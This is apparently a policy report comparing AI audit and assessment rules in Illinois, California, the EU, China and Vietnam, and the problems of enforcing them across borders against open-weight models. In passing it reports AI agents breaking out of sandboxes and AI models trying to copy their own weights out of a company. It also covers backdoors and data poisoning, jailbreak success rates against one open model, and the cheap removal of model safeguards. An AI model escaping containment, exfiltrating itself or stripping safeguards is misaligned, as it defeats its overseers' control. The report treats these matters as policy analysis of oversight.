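The draft is stronger than the Illinois Act in two ways. Verifiers would judge whether a developer's framework and safeguards were adequate, as well as whether the developer followed them. In the example of the two developers, the vague promise to "take appropriate steps" could then count as a failing. Verifiers would also have access to both staff and documents, so they could find out how people actually work. The developer would still choose its verifier, but only from a list of licensed ones.

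Legislators circulate a discussion draft for comment before introducing a bill, so it has no legal force. If Congress passed this one, developers might be able to meet Illinois's requirements by complying with the federal law. A second bipartisan effort is at an even earlier stage. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline for AI safety legislation on 19 November (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

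| Measure | Outside check | Who must accept it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois Act | Yearly audit of compliance with the framework and disclosure rules | Frontier developers with revenue over $500 million | Law; audits from 1 January 2028 |
| California SB 53 | None | Nobody | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | None | Nobody | Law; takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| California SB 1119 | Child-safety audit | Operators of companion chatbots | Signed 10 September 2026 |
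| California AB 1405 | None; sets rules for auditors | Nobody | Law; register due by 1 January 2029 |
| California SB 813 | Risk assessment by a recognised organisation | Nobody; voluntary | Law; criteria due by 1 January 2028 |
| Virginia SB 384 | None; orders a study | Nobody | Law |
| California AB 1 | Evaluators inside the company, chosen by the state | Frontier developers spending over $100 million a year on research and development | Introduced 7 December 2026 |
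| Executive Order 14409 | Government access before release | Nobody; voluntary | Signed 2 June 2026 |
| Great American AI Act | Licensed verifiers, retained twice a year | Large frontier developers | Discussion draft, June 2026 |

### The debate over mandatory audits

#### Testing models before release

Some of the companies that would face audits support them. OpenAI and Anthropic both backed the Illinois bill. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, calls for much stricter rules in a June 2026 essay that the California committee quotes. He compares advanced AI to cars, aircraft and drugs, which modern economies need but which can kill many people if badly designed. He therefore argues that the government should regulate AI much as the Federal Aviation Administration regulates aircraft, with the power to block or reverse the release of an unsafe model.

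Amodei wants qualified outsiders to test every model above a certain level of computing power for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could worsen the other three. These tests could measure how much a model helps a human hacker, which the Illinois definition leaves out.

Anthropic's position has changed since 2024, when it expected the law to require testing but thought it was too early to know what the tests should be. Amodei now argues that the risks are no longer abstract. But good tests are still hard to design. Anthropic's own checks of Mythos 5 gave no warning of how it would behave in the summer's incidents, so a regulator that relied on similar tests might have approved it.

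Anthropic also proposed independent evaluators who would have access to a developer's most capable models. They would publish a review of the developer's risk report, saying where they disagreed with it and whether the developer's redactions were justified. This would help with the problem in Illinois, where the developer decides what to remove from the auditor's report. Anthropic suggests government or pooled funding so that evaluators don't depend on any one developer for income.

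As a large company, Anthropic can afford such a system more easily than most of its competitors. That may give it a commercial reason to support one, but doesn't make its arguments wrong.

#### Ordinary security first

EFF argues that established security practices could have prevented or limited the Hugging Face incident. If EFF is right, legislators could get much of the benefit by requiring audits of well-understood safeguards, without waiting for researchers to learn how to predict a model's behaviour.

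The two approaches are compatible and cover different threats. Better sandboxing wouldn't stop a customer from using a model for hacking, and testing the model's hacking ability wouldn't reveal an open internet connection. The Illinois Act doesn't guarantee either kind of check, since the developer decides what to include in its framework.

#### Too few auditors and no agreed standards

The California Chamber of Commerce and three technology trade groups called the AI auditing industry "virtually non-existent" in a letter that the committee quotes. They argued that auditors need professional standards, proof of expertise, a duty of confidentiality, and consequences for misconduct. Without these, a company could give its secrets to an unqualified firm and get a report that nobody had reason to trust.

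This objection is serious, and News From The States' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) also reports that lawmakers are still learning what AI evaluators do. But the trade groups raised it against AB 1405, the bill that created a register of auditors and rules for their conduct. Firms also have little reason to train auditors until someone is required to hire them. Illinois passed its law in 2026 and set audits to start in 2028, which gave the industry about 18 months to prepare.

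The lack of standards is less of a problem for the Illinois audit than it would be for the tests Amodei wants. Accountants already know how to check whether a company follows its written procedures, but nobody has an equally reliable way to show that a model is safe to release.

#### Cost and smaller developers

An audit costs about the same whatever the developer's revenue, so requiring every developer to have one would favour large companies. Brundage and colleagues estimate that a basic audit costs $300,000 to $600,000, which is about 0.1% of revenue for a company that brings in $500 million and 6% to 12% for one that brings in $5 million.

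The Illinois threshold exempts small developers, which largely resolves this objection. AB 1 would cover smaller developers and probably cost more, since the evaluators would work inside the company. If a developer with a $100 million research budget had to pay $3 million a year for a team of evaluators, that would take 3% of the budget. The company could probably afford it, but would have less to spend on its own security staff.

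High thresholds also leave gaps. Illinois would not require an audit of a small company that fine-tunes an open-weight model for hacking, or of a volunteer who makes a quantized copy with a hidden backdoor. Auditing everyone who adapts a model would be impractical, so signatures and checks by model hubs seem more realistic for these cases.

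## Audit and assessment duties in Europe and Asia

An Illinois auditor will check whether a developer keeps its promises but won't have to test its models. In the European Union, by contrast, most leading developers have agreed to let outsiders test their models, but no independent auditor has to report on whether they meet their legal duties as a whole.

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets security rules for AI systems that do sensitive jobs, such as screening job applicants, and separate security rules for the most capable general-purpose models, such as GPT and Claude. China and Vietnam also require assessments of some AI systems, though they focus less on the security of the model itself.

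### High-risk systems in the EU

The Act's list of high-risk uses includes employment, education, credit, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. AI that is part of a regulated product, such as a medical device, can also count as high-risk. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to be accurate, robust and secure enough for their purpose, and to withstand outsiders' attempts to change how they behave. Where appropriate, the provider (the company that markets the system under its own name) must guard against poisoned training data, tampered pre-trained models and inputs designed to cause mistakes.

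Before selling a system, the provider must complete a conformity assessment showing that it meets the Act's requirements. For most stand-alone systems, the provider does this itself by checking its own quality procedures and technical documentation. A company that sells hiring software can therefore assess the software's cybersecurity itself. New York City requires an independent audit of the same kind of software, but only for bias.

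Biometric systems, such as facial recognition, need an outside examiner called a notified body unless the provider has fully applied harmonised standards. Products such as medical devices go through the procedure in existing product safety law, which often involves a notified body too. The provider generally chooses and pays this body.

For biometric systems, the notified body first reviews the provider's documents. It can ask for the training data, and it must run its own tests if the provider's don't satisfy it. It can examine the model's weights only if every other method has failed to settle whether the system complies. This restriction protects trade secrets but makes the notified body less likely to find a backdoor, since Goldwasser and colleagues proved that queries alone can't rule one out.

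Many high-risk systems will run on another company's model. The Act, as amended this year by the European Union, requires the two companies to agree in writing on the information and technical access that the system's provider needs. This should work when a company rents a model from OpenAI, but it is harder to see how it would work when a company downloads a quantized copy of a model from an anonymous volunteer.

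#### The new start dates

The duties for high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the National Law Review reports that an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus took effect six days earlier and postponed them. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. According to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, the original proposal tied the delay to whether technical standards and assessment bodies were ready.

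A system on the market by the relevant date generally has to comply only if its design later changes significantly. A company could therefore release hiring software in November 2027 and avoid the rules as long as it made only minor updates.

The amendment may also narrow Article 15. If other product laws protect people at least as well, the European Commission can limit the Act's requirements for the products concerned. It has until 2 August 2027 to specify which ones.

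### The most capable models in the EU

Article 55 covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning models capable enough to cause large-scale harm. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the Illinois threshold, poses this risk. It sets no minimum revenue, so a start-up that earns too little to need an Illinois audit could still have duties in the EU.

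Providers must evaluate these models, including by attacking them, and reduce the risks they find. They must also report serious incidents and protect the model and the machines that hold it. These duties began on 2 August 2025. The Commission's AI Office can enforce them from August 2026 for new models and from August 2027 for models already on the market, according to the European Office of Cyprus' *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*.

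The Act gives little detail on how to meet these duties. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out detailed measures that companies can adopt voluntarily to show that they comply. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that have signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. DeepSeek and Alibaba, two Chinese developers of open-weight models, are not on the list.

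Meta refused to sign the EU's AI Code because it thought the Code restricted innovation, according to Newswav's *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code*. Companies that don't sign must still obey the EU AI Act and show in some other way that they do.

#### Protecting the weights

Each signatory sets a "Security Goal", which names the attackers it intends to keep out. These must include insiders, both dishonest staff and AI models trying to copy themselves out of the company. They must also include outside criminals with roughly the resources of ten experienced professionals working for several months with up to €1 million. This minimum is close to RAND's level SL3. A company has to plan for attacks by governments only if it expects them, given what its models can do.

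To meet the goal, a signatory should:

- keep a register of every device and place that holds the weights
- raise an alert when someone copies them to a device the company doesn't manage
- encrypt them in storage and in transit
- check at least every six months which people and programs have access
- run models in sandboxes
- check training data for signs of tampering

The register would help auditors find copies on researchers' laptops that they might otherwise miss. Companies may replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same result. The Code doesn't require them to hash or sign their models, and most of the listed measures guard against theft.

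OpenAI had signed the Code, but its agents broke out of their sandboxes in July 2026. The European Commission accepts in its *General FAQ* that signatories may need time to put the security measures in place.

The Code calls for regular outside security reviews only "if internal expertise is inadequate". A large developer could reasonably claim that its expertise is adequate, though OpenAI's expertise did not prevent the July break-in.

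#### Outside evaluators

The Code is stricter about outside tests of the model. Signatories must assess four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, large-scale manipulation and cyberattacks. The cyberattack risk includes models that help human hackers, which the Illinois definition mostly leaves out.

The company must test the model and also bring in qualified evaluators who don't depend on it financially. These evaluators should get the version with the fewest safeguards and, where appropriate, access to its written reasoning and internal calculations. Samwald and colleagues consider 20 business days enough for most tests. The company may not store or analyse the evaluators' questions without permission, which makes it harder to prepare a model for the test in the way Luck and colleagues demonstrated.

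Under one of two exceptions, a company can skip outside evaluation if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. The new model must score no higher on relevant benchmarks and have no known differences that would materially increase the risk. The earlier model can be one released before the Code was published in July 2025, so it may never have had an outside evaluation.

The other exception is for companies that can't find a qualified evaluator, for example after a public call lasting 20 business days. They must then allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the model is safe to release. This exception could matter a lot because so few evaluators are available.

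By the time a company releases a model, it must normally give the AI Office a report explaining why the risks are acceptable. The report includes any available findings from outside evaluators and at least five random examples from each relevant test. The company can redact the report only where national security law requires it, whereas officials in Illinois are guaranteed only the redacted audit report. The public in Europe gets a summary at most, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce the risks.

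If a company deliberately changes a model in a way that materially undermines its case for releasing it, the Code also requires the company to reassess the risks and update the report before releasing the new version. The company must generally update the reports on its most capable models every six months anyway.

These measures include many parts of an audit. Evaluators test the model, another firm may review the company's security, and the company assesses its own compliance at least once a year. But only the AI Office sees all the reports, and nobody outside the company has to combine the results into a signed opinion, as the lead auditor must in Illinois.

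#### Open-weight models

A signatory to the Code has to protect a model's weights only until it publishes them, since there is then nothing left to steal. Users still need to know whether their copy is genuine, but the Code does not help them check. The signatory must still evaluate the model and consider how well its safeguards would survive if someone retrained the model to remove them.

Closed models are exempt from the security measures if they are less capable than at least one model whose weights anyone can download, presumably because a thief would gain little from stealing them. As open-weight models improve, more closed models will become exempt.

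The exemption makes sense for theft but not for tampering, because an attacker who got into the servers of an exempt model could plant a backdoor that affected every customer, however good the free alternatives were. Article 55 still requires adequate cybersecurity for any model with systemic risk, so the Commission might not accept the exemption as an excuse for leaving such a model unprotected.

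#### What the AI Office can inspect and fine

Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to demand information, test models and order companies to reduce risks. It can fine a provider up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini (2026). For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the limit would be €300 million, compared with $1 million for a first violation in Illinois. The AI Office can also fine a company just for refusing to provide information, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

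*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the European Commission demand access to a model's weights, source code and servers for inspections, even beyond the access the company's own employees have. The Commission can also make the company switch off logging so that the company can't see the tests. This protects the test questions, but it also removes a record that could reveal someone misusing the inspectors' access. The regulation therefore allows switching off logging only as far as the evaluation requires.

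The Commission can appoint outside experts to do the testing. When judging their independence, it must consider their contracts with AI providers over at least the previous 12 months. Many of the best evaluators work with the large developers, so a strict approach could leave few to choose from. In urgent cases, the Commission can keep a model off the market before it opens formal proceedings.

These are stronger powers than any regulator has under the Illinois Act, but the AI Office doesn't plan to use them routinely. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* describes technical discussions with companies as its "first tool of choice". The office may not have enough staff to do much more. Lawfare cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that found the office's projected staffing inadequate and recommended at least 160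 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

### China: testing what the model says

China requires a security assessment of generative AI services that are open to the public and could influence public opinion, such as chatbots. The provider carries out the assessment and submits a report when it files the service with the authorities, according to the 2024 *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* from TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee.

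A newer national standard, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), numbered *GB/T 45654-2025*, took effect on 1 November 2025. Its catalogue entry lists it as recommended, but its stated purpose includes supporting the filing process, so a provider that ignored it would probably have trouble getting a service approved.

Most of the standard concerns content. It lists 31 risks, including incitement to overthrow the socialist system, discrimination and breaches of privacy. The provider must write at least 2,000 test questions covering all of these risks and test the model on at least 1,000 of them. At least 90% of the answers must be free of the listed risks. The model must also refuse at least 95% of the questions it is supposed to refuse and no more than 5% of acceptable ones.

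The security requirements are much less exact. Providers must regularly check the model for backdoors and audit the code and software frameworks they use. They must also watch for malicious inputs and separate the computers that train the model from those that serve the public. The standard has nothing comparable to the European Code's measures against theft of the weights. TC260's 2024 document also required an assessment of the hardware and software supply chain.

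An assessor verifies the backdoor checks by reading the provider's plans and records. The standard doesn't specify which scanner to use or how many backdoors it should detect, so a provider could pass with a poor scanner if it kept good records.

The checks on training data are unlikely to find poisoned documents either. People must read at least 4,000 randomly chosen items, and 96% must be acceptable. If 250 poisoned documents were hidden among 155 million, as in the earlier example based on the experiment by Souly and colleagues, a sample of 4,000 would have about a 0.6% chance of including one. An automated check of at least 10% of the data would probably include about 25 of them. But the automated check is for illegal or harmful content, and a trigger phrase followed by gibberish would not normally count.

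Companies that have to follow the standard, including Baidu, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek, helped write it. That may make the tests more practical, but it also gave the companies a chance to keep them easy. In a note on its translation of the State Administration for Market Regulation standard, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology questions whether China can enforce the stricter measures when its AI companies compete fiercely and update their models quickly.

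The standard applies to services, including those that run on a user's own device, so a developer that only posts weights on a model hub doesn't seem to need an assessment under it.

### Vietnam: certificates for high-risk systems

Vietnam's *Law on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which took effect on 1 March 2026, requires a conformity assessment for every high-risk system before use and again after significant changes. The prime minister decides which systems are high-risk and which of those need a certificate from a registered or recognised outside body. Providers of other high-risk systems can do the assessment themselves or hire such a body.

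Vietnam's government issued the first detailed rules in a decree that took effect on 1 May, according to Tilleke & Gibbins' *Vietnam Takes Major Step in AI Governance with New Guiding Decree* (2026). A list of 46 AI systems followed on 15 August. Morrison Foerster reports that existing high-risk systems have until 1 March 2027 to comply, or until September 2027 in education, healthcare and banking.

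The assessment covers risk management, data quality, technical documentation, human supervision and incident handling. The law addresses security mainly through a general duty to keep systems safe and secure. Unlike Article 15 of the EU's AI Act, it doesn't list particular attacks, though technical standards could add them.

Vietnam also gives developers' secrets more protection. A provider explaining a high-risk system to the authorities doesn't have to disclose source code, detailed algorithms or "parameter sets", which would include the weights. It is less clear whether a provider could also withhold them from an outside certification body. If it could, the certifier would be as limited as an auditor who can only query a model.

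Once systems are in use, officials inspect high-risk ones periodically, or sooner if they see signs of a violation. Medium-risk systems can also face sample tests or an assessment by an independent organisation. Officials can suspend a system if they find that the provider described it dishonestly.

South Korea's AI Basic Act imposes a narrower duty. It requires companies to identify, assess and reduce the risks of AI systems trained with more computing power than a set threshold, and to submit the results to the science ministry. The companies assess the risks themselves, so it isn't an outside audit.

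### Comparing the rules

| | EU, high-risk systems | EU, most capable models | China | Vietnam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Sale or use in a listed field or regulated product | Systemic risk, presumed above 10^25 training operations | Public generative AI service that can influence opinion | Use of a high-risk system |
| Examiner | Usually the provider; a notified body for some systems | The provider and, under the Code, outside evaluators; the AI Office can inspect | The provider, which reports to the authorities | The provider or an outside body, depending on the system |
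| What they examine | Quality procedures and documents; sometimes tests of the system | The model's dangerous abilities and safeguards; the company's security | The model's answers, training data and security records | Risk management, data, documents and human supervision |
| What the public sees | Basic details of most stand-alone systems in an EU database | A summary, where necessary | Lists of services that have filed, but not their assessments | Assessment results on a government portal, subject to secrecy rules |
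| Sanctions | Fines of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover; withdrawal | Fines of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover; restriction or recall | Warnings, orders to correct problems, suspension | Reclassification, suspension or recall, and other legal penalties |

Only China requires every covered model to meet a numerical pass mark, and that mark applies to content. European evaluators test for hacking ability, but each company decides what level of risk is acceptable. This makes results harder to compare across companies, though a fixed mark would be hard to justify while researchers still disagree about how to measure the danger.

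Assessors in all these places can rely heavily on documents when they assess the security of the company itself. The European Code comes closest to requiring a practical test, because it calls for frequent simulated attacks on a company's networks. But the company's own staff may carry out these attacks, and the Code doesn't specify whether the attacks must cover a contractor's test systems, such as the ones Irregular built for Anthropic.

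## Enforcing signatures and audits across borders

In 2026 the Chinese company Zhipu AI, also known as Z.ai, released the weights of its model GLM-5.3. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) found that the model could build complete, working exploits without human help. Simple tricks got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests, while the same tricks failed against Claude. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with Zhipu, but the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also judged GLM-5.3 the open-weight model most capable of hacking.

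An auditor from Illinois is unlikely to visit Zhipu, and anyone can already get a copy of its model. A government that wants to control such a model has to find someone else in the supply chain who will obey its rules.

### How closely open models follow closed ones

A rule that binds only American developers covers the most capable models until someone abroad publishes an equally capable one, which now takes a few months. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures this lag by finding when a publicly available closed model first reached each open model's score. On 3 December, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, had a score that closed models had reached 93 days earlier. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. *Open-weight models*, by the research group Epoch AI, put the average lag at four months in May.

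Open models seem to be somewhat further behind on hacking. Barry's *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months*, published on 16 October, gives that estimate for GLM-5.3 on Epoch AI's index of cyber ability. In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found a gap of four to seven months for two earlier Chinese models, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. The two organisations use different tests, so the figures don't show that the gap grew between July and October.

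AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported in December that the gap had broadly held. Kimi K3.1 Pro did about as well on three simulated networks as Mythos 5, which dates from June. Neither model got through the hardest network.

Suppose an American company releases a model that is much better at hacking on 1 January 2028, the day the Illinois audits begin. If foreign open-weight models remain three to seven months behind, one could match it between April and August. The first Illinois audit report might not be finished by then.

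A few months can still be valuable. Anthropic at first gave Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier model with abilities similar to GLM-5.3's, only to trusted defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. GLM-5.3 arrived about five months later. Defenders then had to install the fixes quickly. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for Firefox into working exploits for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. The fixes were already public, but users had not yet received the updates.

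### The developer

A government can easily fine a company that has staff, money or customers in its territory. The Illinois Act also covers foreign companies, because it defines a developer to include any corporation, wherever it is based. If a large Chinese developer made a frontier model available in Illinois and ignored the Act, the Attorney General could sue. Collecting the fine would be much harder, since courts generally don't enforce penalties owed to a foreign government.

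The more practical threat is to cut the company off from its customers. This works best against a company that sells access to its model, because customers have to keep paying it. A company that gives away its weights has less to lose, and people who have downloaded them no longer need the company.

The US Commerce Department put Zhipu on its Entity List in January 2025, so anyone supplying the company with technology covered by US export rules needs a licence. The listing doesn't stop Americans from downloading Zhipu's models. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the select committee on China, estimates that anyone can remove the safeguards from Zhipu's GLM-5.3 with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing.

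Other proposals would punish developers for how they built their models. Bloomberg Government's *US House to Weigh Penalties on AI Model Copying by Chinese Firms* (2026) describes a draft bill by Representative Bill Huizenga that would require the government to identify companies in China and Russia that improperly copy American models by querying them, and to consider sanctioning those companies. A company could avoid these sanctions by training its models without improper copying, and would not have to sign them or have them audited.

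China's own government is in the best position to stop a release. According to the House Homeland Security Committee, Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. But China's State Council has called for an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence", which gives officials a reason to let releases continue.

### Model hubs and cloud providers

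Once Zhipu publishes the weights of GLM-5.3, the next organisation a government can reach is the hub that hosts them. Hugging Face is an American company, so an American court could order it to remove the model, refuse unsigned models or warn users about certain developers.

The United States has used this approach against TikTok, the Chinese-owned video app. A 2024 law set large fines for app stores and hosting companies that continued to distribute or support the app after a deadline. Apple and Google removed it from their American stores in January 2025 and restored it the next month, after the government assured them that it would not enforce the law.

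A ban on hosting a model would be easier to avoid than a ban on an iPhone app, because most iPhone users get their apps from Apple's store, while a model's files can come from any website. Alibaba runs a large hub in China called ModelScope, and people can also share models directly with one another. In 2023 someone leaked Meta's first Llama model this way within about a week of its release, although Meta had offered the weights only to approved researchers.

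Hugging Face could compare uploads with the hashes of banned files, but this would catch only exact copies. If a volunteer downloads GLM-5.3, quantizes it and uploads the result as "FastCoder", the new files will have different hashes, and neither the name nor the description has to mention Zhipu. Hugging Face would have to examine the weights of every new upload to find such modified versions.

FastCoder's next user may want to run it on rented computers, since large models need expensive chips. A government can order a cloud provider to remove a model from its catalogue or stop serving a customer. Enforcement is harder when customers upload their own model files, because the provider knows who pays and how much computing they use, but usually not which model they run. Many businesses would object if the provider searched their files to find out.

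*US Lawmakers Target China AI Loophole with Cloud Security Act* (2026) describes a bill that Representatives Josh Gottheimer and John Moolenaar introduced in June. The bill would let cloud providers voluntarily report suspected misuse by foreign adversaries to the Commerce Department. The sponsors mainly want to stop Chinese companies from renting American chips that they aren't allowed to buy. An American who ran FastCoder on a rented machine would probably attract no attention.

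### The software that loads the model

A law could require model-loading software to reject files without an acceptable signature. This would be a sensible default for a hospital or bank, where administrators control the computers and want to keep counterfeit models out.

A signature requirement in loading software would do little to stop someone who wanted to run a banned model. Most of the popular loading programs, including llama.cpp, are open source, so a user can delete the check or use an older version. Apple can enforce its rules on Mac apps more effectively because it controls the operating system, but it still lets users override its warnings. The requirement would still help protect people from files they don't want.

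### Government buyers and the China FIREWALL Act

A government has much more control over its own purchases. On 1 October 2026, Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Nick LaLota introduced the China FIREWALL Act (H.R. 10670), which would bar federal agencies from buying or using AI models made by "foreign entities of concern". *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that the White House Office of Management and Budget would have 60 days after the bill became law to issue rules for carrying it out. Agencies would have to remove covered models from their existing systems, with limited exceptions for law enforcement, national security and security research.

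The ban would also cover software built on a restricted model. If an American start-up used FastCoder in its accounting software, an agency could not buy the software, even if the start-up did not know that FastCoder came from Zhipu. The start-up would have to trace the model's origin to keep its government customers.

An earlier bill, the No Adversarial AI Act of June 2025, would have the government maintain a public list of models from foreign adversaries. The Star's *China-tied AI tools like DeepSeek face US federal ban over ‘threat’* (2025) reports that officials would update the list every 180 days. An agency could therefore check a list almost six months old, even though new versions appear every few months.

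Section 1651 of the Senate's proposed defence act for fiscal 2027 would ban the Pentagon from using models from companies such as Zhipu, Moonshot AI and Alibaba, according to Zhou. It would also address renamed copies by banning models "substantially derived" from these companies' models through fine-tuning, quantization, merging or distillation (training one model on another's answers). Neither this provision nor the China FIREWALL Act had become law when Zhou described them in mid-October.

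Officials might recognise a quantized copy by comparing its weights with the original's. A distilled model is harder to recognise because it can have entirely different weights, so the government would depend largely on what suppliers disclose. A signed provenance attestation would at least show who made a false statement. American law lets the government recover three times its losses from a contractor who knowingly makes a false claim for payment.

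These bans would not affect private companies with no government customers. The House Homeland Security Committee requested documents from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the Cursor programming tool, and concluded that American businesses already use Chinese open-weight models widely but that much of this use is hard to track. Airbnb, for example, uses Alibaba's Qwen for customer service. The Trump administration has considered requiring companies to say on their websites which Chinese models they use, Reuters reported in *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026), but in November it was unclear whether the proposal had much support. Companies can disclose only what they know, so a company using a renamed Chinese model might honestly report that it used none.

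### The border

A 2025 bill by Senator Josh Hawley would prohibit importing AI technology from China or exporting it there, according to his office's *Hawley Introduces Legislation to Decouple American AI Development from Communist China*. Customs officers can stop a shipment of chips, but they don't inspect downloads. China filters much of its internet traffic and could try to block a foreign model hub. The United States has no national filter, so it would have to find and prosecute people who had downloaded a banned model.

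Courts could also block an import ban imposed by the president alone. The main sanctions law, from 1977, doesn't let the president restrict imports of "informational materials". In 2020 a federal judge relied partly on this exception when he blocked an attempt to ban TikTok downloads. It is unclear whether the exception also covers model weights. Congress could avoid the problem by passing a new law, though that law might still conflict with the constitutional right to free speech.

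Controlling exports is easier when only a few companies have the weights. In January 2025 the Commerce Department issued a rule that required licences to export the weights of the most capable closed models but exempted published weights. In May the department announced that it would withdraw the rule. Such controls can keep a closed model from moving abroad, but they can't stop a foreign developer from publishing its own model.

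In June 2026 the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the US, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, urged organisations to prepare for faster attacks. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) takes their warning to mean that governments can no longer reserve AI's hacking abilities for well-meaning users. This seems right for abilities that open models already have, but governments may still be able to delay the spread of newer abilities.

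If someone copies FastCoder to a private computer and disconnects it from the internet, Zhipu, Hugging Face and the US government can't delete that copy or force its owner to update it. They could withdraw a signature or certificate, but the owner could stop checking it. Police can still arrest someone who uses the model to commit a crime if they can identify that person and act in the country where the person lives.

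### Whose certificates count?

A government seeking to ban GLM-5.3 might want Zhipu to sign it, because a signature would make unmodified copies easy to identify. But someone would first have to confirm which key belongs to Zhipu. OMS lets each user decide whom to trust. A law requiring signatures would have to specify which certificate authorities counted, or a developer could comply by signing its own certificate.

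Websites have had the same problem for decades. When a browser connects to a secure website, it checks that the site's certificate comes from an authority on a list kept by the browser's maker. Normally, any authority on the list can vouch for any website, so one careless authority can put everyone at risk.

#### DigiNotar

In the summer of 2011, a hacker broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, and issued at least 531 false certificates. Someone used one of them, for Google, to intercept connections from about 300,000 internet addresses, nearly all in Iran, and could have read users' email. DigiNotar discovered the break-in on 19 July and revoked the false certificates it found, but it missed the Google one and didn't warn the public.

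An Iranian user exposed the attack in late August, after Google's Chrome browser displayed a warning. Chrome had a built-in list of authorities that could vouch for Google's sites, and DigiNotar wasn't on it. Someone using an AI model gets similar protection by specifying the expected signer.

Browser makers then stopped trusting DigiNotar altogether, and within weeks the company was bankrupt. This also affected honest customers, including the Dutch government, which used DigiNotar's certificates for its services. Microsoft delayed its update in the Netherlands to give officials time to replace the certificates. If one authority vouched for most of a country's AI developers, users would face a similar choice between trusting a compromised authority and losing access to many genuine models.

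Auditors had certified DigiNotar against a European standard before the attack. The investigation found weak passwords, missing antivirus protection and outdated software. Requiring audits of the authorities that vouch for model developers would therefore be useful but not sufficient. Partly in response to DigiNotar, Google led the development of public logs of website certificates so that website owners could spot false certificates quickly. Sigstore's log serves the same purpose for models.

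#### The European dispute over browsers

In 2021 the European Commission proposed requiring browsers to accept certain website certificates from authorities approved by EU governments. Hundreds of security researchers and Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, objected. They feared that a government could pressure an approved authority into issuing false certificates and then spy on people's connections. Browser makers might not be allowed to reject that authority the way they had rejected DigiNotar.

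Supporters argued that a few mostly American companies should not decide which European authorities people could trust. They also wanted browsers to show who legally owned a website, which is reasonable because an approved authority checks a company's identity more thoroughly than most certificates require.

The final law, adopted in 2024, still requires browsers to accept the certificates but lets browser makers take precautions when they have substantiated concerns about a security breach. The browser maker must notify the authorities, who investigate and can ask it to end the precautions. The law also makes clear that browsers can keep using their own security rules for encrypted connections. It is still uncertain what would happen if a browser maker and a government disagreed during an attack.

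#### When countries reject each other's authorities

In 2022, after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, some foreign certificate authorities stopped serving sanctioned Russian organisations, so Russia created a state authority to replace them. The Russian browser Yandex accepts the state authority's certificates, but the major Western browsers do not, so a Russian bank's website can appear secure in one browser and unsafe in another.

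Model signing could split in a similar way. Sigstore's public service relies on American companies for its usual logins, so sanctions might prevent some foreign developers from using it. China has its own cryptographic standards, including the SM2 signature method and the SM3 hash function, which many Western programs don't support. A model signed correctly under Chinese rules might therefore fail a foreign government's check.

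The developer could publish two signatures, one from an authority in each country. If users accepted either signature, an attacker would only have to fool the weaker authority. If they required both, either country could block a new release by refusing to issue a certificate. Most users would be safer getting the developer's public key directly and saving it, without depending on either government.

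### Whose audits count?

A signature check gives the same result in two countries if both use the same rules. Audits depend more on judgment, so a country needs some reason to trust a foreign auditor.

#### Lessons from the Common Criteria

Governments have already solved part of this problem for security products such as firewalls and smart cards. Under the Common Criteria, a licensed laboratory tests a product against a shared standard, and a national body checks the laboratory's work and issues a certificate. More than 30 countries have agreed to recognise one another's certificates. They also review one another's certification bodies, which gives each country some assurance that the others aren't certifying products that don't meet the standard.

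The Common Criteria have seven levels of assurance, but since 2014 the international arrangement for recognising certificates has generally covered only the lowest two, along with products tested against jointly written requirements. Some European countries recognise higher levels among themselves. China and Russia don't belong to the arrangement, and a member can refuse to recognise a certificate for a product that will protect classified information.

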